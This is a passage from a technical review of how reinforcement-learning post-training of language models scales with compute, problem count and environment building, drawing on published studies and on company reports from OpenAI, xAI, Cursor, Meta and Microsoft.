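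Larger batches (more material per update) and longer attempts both raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but slowed early training. The fitted constants imply that after 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 79% of its total gain and the run with longer attempts only 18%. A developer who compared the two at that point would have chosen the setting with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing fitted curves instead of scores at a fixed compute budget, and prioritizing a higher ceiling over speed. This advice is less useful to developers who will stop training well before they approach the ceiling.

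### A power law for the failure rate

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied how the curve changes with model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters that share one design. For each size, they trained both the pretrained model and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, with three runs of each, and tested them on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

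They tracked the failure rate L, the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, and fitted a power law:

log L = −k × log C + E

C is again the RL compute. The exponent k gives the slope and E sets the starting level, and both differ between models. They found that the formula k = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N) fits the exponent well, where N is the number of parameters. The exponent rises with model size but levels off toward the limit K_max. It reaches half that limit when N = N₀.

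With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, which removes about 21% of the failures. Halving the failures takes about 1,000 times as much compute. A model that fails on 50% of the problems would fail on about 40% after a tenfold increase, 32% after a hundredfold increase and 25% after a thousandfold increase.

Tan and colleagues report K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters for the pretrained models. The exponents below are calculated from those two constants, and the last column gives the measured failure rates.

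| Parameters (billions) | Exponent k | Failures removed by ten times the compute | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 0.014 | 3% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 6% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.047 | 10% | 71% |
| 14 | 0.070 | 15% | 61% |
| 32 | 0.096 | 20% | 49% |
| 72 | 0.114 | 23% | 44% |

The smallest model hardly benefits from reinforcement learning. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises the exponent by 0.023, and going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by only 0.018. If the formula holds, each tenfold increase in compute would eliminate at most 27% of the remaining failures, even for a very large model in this family.

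Larger models started with a lower failure rate and improved faster, so they usually did better for the same compute. Among the largest models, however, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one early on. Each training step takes less compute for a smaller model, so it gets more steps from the same amount.

Tan and colleagues tested the leveling-off by fitting the constants without the 72-billion-parameter model. They got a K_max of 0.152, which implies an exponent of 0.122 for that model. This is close to the 0.114 in the table, and they count it as a successful prediction. The fit predicts only the slope, because they give no formula for the starting level E. They also had no larger Qwen2.5 model to check the limit itself. Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, followed the same pair of formulas with a smaller limit of 0.089, so the numbers in the table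 are specific to Qwen.

The order of the problems may also have affected the slope. Tan and colleagues sorted the training problems from easy to hard, so a model that had used more compute had also reached harder problems, and their effects can't be separated in the curve.

They also varied how many attempts a 7-billion-parameter model made at each problem, from 4 to 32. The best number of attempts increased with the compute budget. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but they kept the total batch size fixed by including fewer problems when they increased the number of attempts.

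Tan and colleagues' exponents (k) of around 0.1 aren't comparable with Khatri and colleagues' values of B, which are nearly 20 times larger. B describes how fast a model closes the gap to a ceiling well below 100%, while k describes how fast the failure rate falls toward zero, assuming there is no ceiling. The two formulas disagree about whether a ceiling exists, and Tan and colleagues' data don't show which is right. In an appendix, they fit an S-shaped curve with a floor under the failure rate to the same runs, and it also works well, even when they fit it to only the first 30% of the training steps.

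### Why short runs fit both curves

The middle of a saturating curve resembles log-linear growth, as noted earlier, and the invented example from above shows how long the resemblance can last. Someone who measured that curve only between 1,250 and 20,000 GPU-hours could draw a straight line that adds 4.5 points with every doubling:

| GPU-hours | Saturating curve (%) | Log-linear growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
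| 1,250 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 2,500 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| 5,000 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| 20,000 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 40,000 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| 80,000 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| 160,000 | 59.1 | 67.5 |

Over a sixteenfold range of compute, the two curves never differ by more than half a point. Real measurements are too noisy to detect a gap that small, because repeating the same run shifted Khatri and colleagues' fitted ceiling by up to 1.5 points. One doubling beyond that range, the gap is still under 2 points. It becomes obvious only after two or three doublings, which require the most compute.

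The real runs have the same problem. In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, the fitted curve reaches 21% of the total gain at 5,000 GPU-hours, 46% at 10,000 and 74% at 20,000, which is nearly a straight line when compute is plotted on a log scale. If that line continued, the model would reach its ceiling at about 40,000 GPU-hours and then exceed it, but the fitted curve has started to bend by then and is at 90%.

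Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested log-linear growth and the saturating curve on the same two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each. They fitted both curves to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, which brought total compute to nearly twice that used by step 200.

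Up to step 200, the log-linear and saturating fits were often almost indistinguishable, and on average each explained more than 99% of the variation in the scores. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run with added programming problems flattened. The saturating curve described this second run better on two sets of mathematics problems, on a planning test and on the average over all the tests. The log-linear fit increasingly overestimated its scores as training continued.

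Two runs aren't enough to show that the programming problems caused the flattening. The run that included them may have been further along its curve, since at step 200 it solved 46.2% of the 2024 AIME competition problems, compared with 33.1% for the run on mathematics alone. The mathematics run stayed log-linear but could still flatten later, because a single doubling is about the shortest extension that could have revealed a difference.

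Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model of training, as approximations that hold over a limited range of compute. They think most projects stop long before a plateau appears. For a developer with a modest budget, a straight line on a logarithmic axis may therefore be a good forecast of the next doubling of compute. It is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a hundred times the compute, and the published tests of language models extend the fitted curves to only about two to three times the compute.

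### Problems unlike the training problems

Khatri et al. and Tan et al. both fitted their curves to performance on held-out problems from the same collections as the training problems. This is common practice in pretraining research and makes the curves smoother. But the curves then describe how well a model learns one kind of problem, which most users care about only indirectly.

Performance on other mathematics tests improved along with the held-out score. Khatri and colleagues saw a consistent rise on AIME, and Tan and colleagues saw gains on tests from GSM8K to AIME. But even within mathematics, the two measures do not always improve together. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the held-out pass rate kept rising, so the fitted curve did not show the plateau.

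The connection is weaker outside mathematics. After Tan and colleagues' training, the models were barely better at programming or science questions, and some of the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' extrapolations were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Their mathematics training also lowered the Qwen model's score on a test of using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%, while training on the same problems raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43.3% to 52.6%. A curve fitted to one model on one kind of task therefore can't be used to predict even whether another model will improve or get worse on another task.

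### Scaling laws in games

Researchers studied scaling laws for reinforcement learning in games before language models. Games have a built-in verifier, since the program that runs the game also keeps score. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), Jones (2021) showed that the playing strength of programs trained on a board game rose predictably with training compute, and that this relation changed predictably with the size of the game. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found that the average score in single-player games need not rise smoothly, so they measured each program by the least compute that could have produced an equally good one. By this measure, performance followed a power law in model size and the amount of play.

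That measure can't forecast a score, because it is an amount of compute. To make forecasts, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch on Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels for each session. To compare two trained networks, they had both play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They used the wins to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

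Ratings grew log-linearly with compute. Each tenfold increase added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the better-trained network to win about 80% and 78% of the levels, respectively. A log-linear fit to budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 operations missed the best ratings at 10^18 by 41 and 45 points. At 10^19, a hundred times beyond the fitted range, it was about 80 points too high in both games. These extrapolations go much further than any of those for language models. The overestimates at 10^19 are consistent with slowing growth, but two games are too few to be sure.

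The forecasts worked only with Elo ratings. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to the average game score, it predicted poorly in Starpilot and didn't even fit the existing data in Craftax. But an Elo rating only ranks networks against one another and doesn't measure how much of the game any of them has mastered. By Craftax's own measure, their largest run reached 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, but it used 135 billion frames of play, while the earlier one used 4 billion.

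Craftax also produced an anomaly that led Zheng and colleagues to argue against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. The best network size normally grows with the compute budget, but in Craftax a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the networks replacing one skill with another instead of adding to what they could do. A player earns points for defeating enemies and more for entering a dungeon, which is harder to reach. The networks first learned to fight, then stopped fighting as they learned to find the dungeon, because they didn't need to fight to get in. Extra capacity was of little use during this change, and the smaller network could play more frames for the same compute.

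The records of what the networks achieved during training support this account, although Zheng and colleagues call it a conjecture. The reversal is fairly weak evidence against scaling laws in general, because it happened at budgets far below the ones the researchers used for their forecasts, and the law for the best network size was off by only 3% in the same game at 10^18 operations. But it shows how a regular trend can break down for a while when an environment rewards several competing skills. A model has less occasion to trade one skill for another on a set of mathematics problems with one answer each than on a long task with many separate rewards.

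## How many different problems does reinforcement learning need?

A few thousand problems can be enough for a long run of reinforcement learning, because the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem. In some experiments, training on a single problem worked almost as well as training on a thousand, but mainly for models that were already good at the kind of task being tested. On unfamiliar tasks, training on one problem led to little improvement on other types of problems.

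Papers often give one figure for "data" that mixes up three quantities:

total attempts = distinct problems × passes over them × attempts per problem in each pass

With 16 attempts per problem in each pass, one pass over 10,000 problems and 25 passes over 400 problems both produce 160,000 attempts. The two runs use about the same amount of compute, but somebody has to write and check 25 times as many problems for the first.

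Beth's cookie problem shows why reinforcement learning can reuse one answer many times. Early in training, the model may fail to convert dozens to cookies in most of its attempts. The verifier rejects those attempts, and the update makes the mistake rarer. On the next pass the model writes different attempts, perhaps with a different mistake, and the program checks them against the same answer, 6. A worked solution, by contrast, is one fixed text. Once the model gives every token of it a probability close to 100%, imitating it again has almost no loss left to reduce.

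Repetition also has limits in pretraining. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a widely cited finding that returns diminish after roughly four passes over the same text. But training by imitation can tolerate more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over 200 long worked solutions with a single pass over a larger set, using the same number of updates. Repetition produced the better model, even though that model had nearly memorized the 200 solutions. One possible reason is that repetition taught the model to finish its long chains of reasoning.

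### Repeating problems at a fixed training volume

Tan and colleagues tested how many times reinforcement learning can reuse the same problems. They divided their mathematics problems into subsets with the same mix of difficulty and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, making between 1 and 100 passes. Runs with more passes used smaller subsets, so the total amount of training stayed the same. Up to 25 passes, the final failure rate was not significantly worse than with a single pass over a larger set. At 100 passes, the model overfitted, meaning it became too specialized in its training problems and did worse on new ones.

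With 50,000 problem presentations, for example, 25 passes would require 2,000 distinct problems and 100 passes would require 500. The run with the most passes always had the fewest problems, so the experiment can't show whether 100 passes are too many in general or the smallest subset was too small.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a power law for the amount of training data, with the same form as their power law for compute. It fits about as well, and its exponent also levels off in larger models. However, the amount of data grew as each run worked through the training set, so a model that had reached 10,000 problems had also received about ten times as much training as when it had reached 1,000. If repeated problems work nearly as well as new ones, most of the improvement along this curve must come from the extra training. A developer can't use the curve to estimate how much another 10,000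 problems would improve a run of fixed length.

More attempts at each problem can also help a model learn more from the same set of problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a compute budget among problems, attempts and updates. Their main experiments used one set of 6,000 easier mathematics problems and another of 5,000 harder ones. The best number of attempts per problem increased with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems in each update, it levelled off at 512, although the team tried up to 2,048. The team had expected a limit because a fixed set of problems contains only so much to learn. On the easier problems, extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already solve, while on the harder ones they produced rare correct solutions.

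### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single problem. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and had the model make eight attempts at each copy, which gave 1,024 attempts per training step and about two million over 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,209 problems. They scored each model by its average over six mathematics tests.

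| Model | Before training (%) | One problem (%) | Two or four problems (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 |

The problems were selected by first training the model on the whole set and finding those on which its accuracy varied most, but many other problems worked nearly as well for the smallest model.

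One of the best training problems was about the pressure of wind on a sail. The answer key gives 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before any training, the smallest model could usually do every step except the final cube root, and 58% of its attempts ended in 12.7. Training didn't teach it to calculate wind pressure better, since it learned to give the less accurate 12.8, but its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, still rose from 36.0% to 74.0%.

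Much of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer. The untrained model often failed to give a final answer that the scoring program could read. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer key with 929725, a number the model had practically no chance of producing, so its attempts earned no reward. The MATH500 score still rose about 28 points, to 64.4%. The training objective included a small bonus for varied output, which produced a similar gain by itself. With the original key, the best score in this comparison was 74.8%, a gain of about 39 points, so about 10 points depended on useful verdicts from the verifier.

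*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that rewarding format alone recovers most of the gain from training on one problem. Wang and colleagues also found that format accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209 problems. One problem can match the full set partly because one is enough to correct the model's formatting. The effect may be smaller in larger models. *Same Answer, New Box* found that format explained most of the improvement of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside their training field, but almost none of the improvement of one 32-billion-parameter model.

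Wang and colleagues also observed gains that are harder to attribute to format. By step 100, the smallest model was solving its one training problem almost every time. Its average test score still rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when the only example was a geometry problem. By the end, its attempts at the training problem were multilingual gibberish that contained the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

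### Do the results depend on Qwen?

The gains on Llama 3.2 are much smaller. One problem added 1.5 points and the full set added 2.3, so their closeness is weak evidence of how many problems Llama needs.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-problem experiment with a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model, and added logic puzzles. The puzzles come from SynLogic, which contains 35 types of generated puzzle, and Operation, a category of another puzzle benchmark. The one-problem column shows results from training on one problem per field, chosen by Wang and colleagues' method.

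| Model and test | Before training (%) | One problem (%) | Full training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem helped Llama on Operation but didn't help Qwen on SynLogic, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that training on one problem works when the model already has a high pass@k on the task. Where pass@k was low, only the full training set improved performance much.

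The SynLogic comparison is a little unfair to one-problem training, because Qwen never solved the selected puzzle and so received no useful signal from it. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two other puzzles, which the models solved in 1 to 5 of 16 attempts. Both models quickly mastered these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types.

Qwen may also have seen some of the mathematics tests during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math 7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH500 from the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Such contamination makes the MATH500 gains a poor guide to how Qwen would do on new problems. But Wu and colleagues found no sign of contamination in Operation, where training on one problem also worked.

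*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of training problems from 8 to 2,048, drawn at random from those the model sometimes solved. For Qwen models trained on mathematics or science, the number made almost no difference to test scores in the same field. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to make meaningful gains on new problems. With eight mathematics problems, a Llama model nearly reached its best training score after 55 steps, compared with 302 for a small Qwen2.5-Math model. The Llama model had memorized the answers, often with reasoning that did not support them.

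Llama's difficulties came more from its training before reinforcement learning than from its design. After additional pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model also learned from small sets of problems. The results with one or eight problems therefore reflect how much the model already knew more than how much data reinforcement learning needs in general.

### A few hundred generated problems

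Many developers have a few hundred problems and a small budget. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at the data company Snorkel AI, simulated this situation with Qwen3 4B. They wrote programs that generate problems, with answers, about counting numbers, analyzing graphs and tracking objects on a board. They ran ten language models on the problems and called a problem easy if at least two thirds of the models solved it. The mixed sets contained easy, medium and hard problems in equal parts. The table gives accuracy on new problems of all three difficulties.

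| Task and training set | Before training (%) | 100 problems (%) | 200 problems (%) | 500 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Board, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Board, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

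On the counting task, training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty did as well as training on 500 easy ones. Bauer and colleagues conclude that mixed difficulty can make training up to five times as efficient in its use of examples, but the evidence for that number is thin. On the board task, 200 easy problems matched 100 mixed ones. On graphs, easy problems worked better, partly because the model ran out of space before finishing its answers to larger problems. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The counting and board tasks used 200 test problems each (graphs used 500), so the choice of test problems alone gives their results a standard error of about 3.5 points.

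All runs on a task had the same number of steps, so the model saw each of 500 problems only a fifth as often as each of 100. The runs on mixed counting problems were also still improving on validation problems when training ended, so their drop from 43.4% to 35.5% doesn't mean that more problems are harmful. In the other five rows, going from 200 to 500 problems changed the score by less than 5 points. That is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that, for a fixed amount of training, the number of distinct problems matters little within a certain range.

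### Why a fixed set wears out

The model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time, because a group of attempts with identical scores teaches it nothing. Training changes which problems these are. Suppose the model always solves 300 of 1,000 problems, never solves 300 and sometimes solves 400. After some training, it may always solve 250 of those 400 and sometimes solve 50 of the 300 that it never solved. That leaves 200 useful problems, half as many as before.

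This happened on a small scale to Wang and colleagues' model, which trained on a single problem. Without the bonus for varied output, its test scores improved little after about step 150, around the time it had mastered the problem. With the bonus, its attempts stayed more varied and its scores kept improving for longer. A wrong answer key can make a problem useless from the start. One problem in their set had an incorrect answer that the model almost never gave, and another was too difficult. When each was the only training problem, these two produced the smallest gains of any tested.

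A problem set can also be too hard from the start. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. On their graph tasks, the smaller models solved nothing in 16 attempts, so the team had to use larger models. Early in training on SynLogic, Wu and colleagues often drew batches in which no puzzle had both correct and incorrect attempts.

Developers can make a set of problems last longer by removing those the model has mastered and ordering the rest from easy to hard, so that the model reaches difficult problems when it has some chance of solving them. Eventually they need new problems. A program that generates problems is useful here because it can raise the difficulty as the model improves. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) used such a program to control the number of steps in a logical proof and the richness of the logic. The compute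 needed for training followed a power law in the number of steps, with an exponent of 1.04 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the number of steps therefore required about 2 times as much compute for the simple rules and 6 times as much for the richest logic. Presenting the problems in order of difficulty substantially reduced the compute needed.

Training on the richer problems took more resources but also improved performance more on other tasks, adding up to 10.66 points on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly reports that a single artificial problem combining several sciences improved a model more than any single natural problem did. Together with Wu and colleagues' puzzles, these results suggest that many variations on one type of problem are a poor substitute for a range of types.

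Language models can also write problems, but the problems still need reliable answers. Rahman and colleagues cite work in which models trained successfully on data they had generated themselves, but also evidence that long training on rewards derived from a model's own output can make its performance collapse. Using a program to compute the answers avoids this danger, but not every task has such a program.

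### What it takes to build an environment

For school mathematics, a problem is a few lines of text and a numerical answer. For software or office work, the model also needs an environment to act in. If the task is to pay an electricity bill from a savings account on a banking website, the developer needs a working imitation of the site, with invented customers, balances and bills. The imitation must respond sensibly to wrong clicks as well as expected ones, and it must reset to the same state before every attempt. The verifier must confirm that the right company received the right amount and that nothing else changed. A programming task needs the code, a computer to run it on, and tests that accept every correct solution.

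Companies that supply training data say this work is growing quickly. In February 2026, Chetan Rane, who heads product for reinforcement learning environments at Scale AI, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Scale AI has an interest in presenting this as the direction of the industry, and the figure covers only its own projects. It also doesn't show what an environment costs or how much AI developers spend on environments in total.

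Rane's account helps explain why demand could keep rising. He told Kantrowitz that skills learned this way transfer to new situations to some extent but with "fundamental limitations". If so, practice on a banking site will help a model only somewhat with booking concert tickets or keeping accounts, and a developer who wants a model that can do all three will need environments for each.

Once an environment exists, a program can easily turn one bill-payment task into thousands by varying the names, amounts and starting balances. This makes the answers harder to memorize and spreads the work of building the environment over more attempts. But the model will eventually learn all it can from paying bills, and then someone has to build a different kind of task.

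Generated tasks replace some kinds of human work better than others. Bauer and colleagues produced more than 1,500 problems in each of their three fields without anyone writing the answers by hand. People still chose the operations, wrote the templates and built the checkers, and a second language model had to convert the answers to the graph problems into a form the checker could read. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that such problems lack the full complexity of real data, and they did not test whether the gains carried over to problems in ordinary language. In office work, deciding what counts as a properly finished task is often the hard part, and a program that fills in new names and amounts doesn't help with that.

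## What have AI companies' own training runs shown?

Several AI companies have reported that performance kept improving as they scaled up reinforcement learning (RL), often roughly log-linearly. Some of their runs are much larger than the experiments described so far. But most of the charts omit compute, and many of the curves mix the effect of extra training with the effects of changes to the model, the data or the length of its answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used OpenAI's charts to estimate that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. His estimate is a reasonable rough description of OpenAI's first reasoning models, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it still holds.

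### OpenAI's o1 and o3

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute and, in a second chart, against inference compute. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes. It called the training "highly data-efficient" but didn't say how many problems it had used.

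The two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business, but can't spend anything like that on each answer.

The gain from inference compute also depends on how it is used. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A thousand times as many attempts added 19 points, much less than o1 gained from longer reasoning over a smaller range of compute.

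OpenAI (2025) announced o1's successor, o3, in April 2025 and said the company had added "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". In the launch video, OpenAI plotted both models' AIME scores on a single compute axis, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1, but did not explain what kind of compute the axis showed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, concludes in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it was most likely RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still solved about 25% of the problems, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining.

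Because training and reasoning length increased together, o3's best scores don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI reported that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the improvement. But o3 had also learned to use tools such as web search, which may account for some of it.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, rates the models on simulated programming contests from the website Codeforces, using the same kind of rating that human competitors receive.

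| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 |
| o1-preview | 1,258 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more reinforcement learning on programming) | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full method for choosing among attempts | 2,214 |
| Early version of o3 | 2,724 |

The extra reinforcement learning on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and choosing among many attempts with a method OpenAI's engineers designed by hand added another 407. They gave o3 no such method, but it learned to do something similar during training. On some problems it wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs.

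On the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 with the permitted 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions, picked from about 1,000 attempts per problem. More training therefore replaced a good deal of sampling. The paper doesn't give the length of the attempts and describes o3's training compute only as "significantly greater", so readers can't calculate how much inference the additional training saved.

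### From Grok 3 to Grok 4

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. In *Grok 4* (2025), xAI said it had used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It reported smooth gains with more than ten times as much compute as before, and charted scores over the course of training on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* puts the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 at tenfold.

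According to R&D World, Musk said at the launch that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If he meant total training compute, the second increase is hard to reconcile with the other statements. If pretraining compute stayed the same from Grok 3 to Grok 4 and RL compute rose tenfold to match it, total training compute would have less than doubled, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

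xAI also made its training six times as compute-efficient, extended its checkable problems from mainly mathematics and programming to many more fields, and taught the model to use tools. It did not say how much of the improvement came from compute alone. Nor is it clear whether "ten times" counts GPU time or also includes the gain in efficiency.

Outsiders can't work out the missing compute figures from a model's scores. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 20% of its pretraining compute, and cost about $1 million. Epoch AI puts the percentage below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has similar scores to R1, and below 0.01% for Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-reasoning. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so the models needed less reinforcement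 learning.

### Cursor and Meta in 2026

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 from one version of its programming model to the next, without changing the pretrained model. This later training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor says performance kept improving, mostly on difficult tasks, but its evidence is an internal benchmark, and the new version also reasons before acting and can summarize its own work when it runs out of context space. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company gave the next version additional pretraining before reinforcement learning, so comparing it with Composer 1.5 does not isolate the effect of RL compute.

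Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports log-linear growth in the Muse Spark model's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. If training had only made the model repeat solutions it already found fairly often, pass@1 would have risen while pass@16 stayed about the same.

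Memorized answers could also raise both measures on problems the model has practised. Meta therefore tested Muse Spark on tasks outside the training data. Accuracy rose smoothly there too, so memorization is unlikely to be the main explanation. But Meta describes only accuracy on the new tasks, so it's unclear whether pass@16 also improved on them. Meta also doesn't say what the tasks were in the text of its announcement.

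Meta measured RL compute in training steps, but the compute used per step can change a lot during a run because longer attempts take more compute. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. A trend that looks straight when plotted against steps may therefore curve when plotted against compute.

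### Microsoft's long climbs

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report from June 2026, gives by far the most detail about what happened during training. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft kept text generated by language models out of pretraining as far as it could, and the model had seen no worked-out reasoning from other AI models when reinforcement learning began. The company then trained separate versions for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, and combined them into one model.

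The report shows log-linear gains over many thousands of steps. In the science run, Microsoft tracked scores on AIME 2025 and a difficult set of programming problems. In the programming run, it tracked scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems. Each point in the science charts averages three neighboring checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which reduces noise.

Microsoft used GRPO with two changes to keep training stable. One adjusts the limit on updates to keep the model's output varied enough, and the other caps extreme updates. The model first attempted each problem 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of those attempts succeeded, it went on to make 128, and Microsoft trained on the problem only if the full group's success rate was between 10% and 80%. This filters out most of the groups that the model would learn little from, but generating the discarded attempts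 still takes compute.

The science run used more than 5 million problems, about 58% of them in mathematics, and another 160,000 programming problems with tests. To create the environments that the programming run required, Microsoft started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and kept the 4.87 million that were linked to a described problem and met its other criteria. An AI agent tried to build a working environment for each. It succeeded for about 2.08 million, of which 745,452 had usable tests and 265,617 passed the final checks. Microsoft also generated about 130,000 tasks in which the model had to use tools such as booking or inventory systems.

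These numbers are far larger than the few thousand problems that were enough in some smaller experiments. Microsoft did not publish a comparison with a smaller set, so its results don't show whether a long training run needs millions of problems.

The training behind the science curve was also interrupted. Some runs collapsed, especially early on, when small numerical mismatches like those in Khatri and colleagues' experiments built up. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint often failed because the damage was present long before the scores dropped. After a collapse, Microsoft took roughly a million successful attempts from the run, fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate them and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It used the same procedure to move skills to newer pretrained models.

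Microsoft marks the restarts and the changes of pretrained model on a more detailed version of the science chart. The chart also shows the limit on output length, which rose in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Later points on the curve therefore reflect more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better software and, in places, a better pretrained model. The log-linear trend describes how fast Microsoft's whole process improved the model. An uninterrupted run with everything else fixed might well have flattened earlier.

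The finished model solved 97.0% of the 2025 AIME problems, so researchers will need harder tests to see whether log-linear growth continues in future runs.

### Ord's comparison of training and inference

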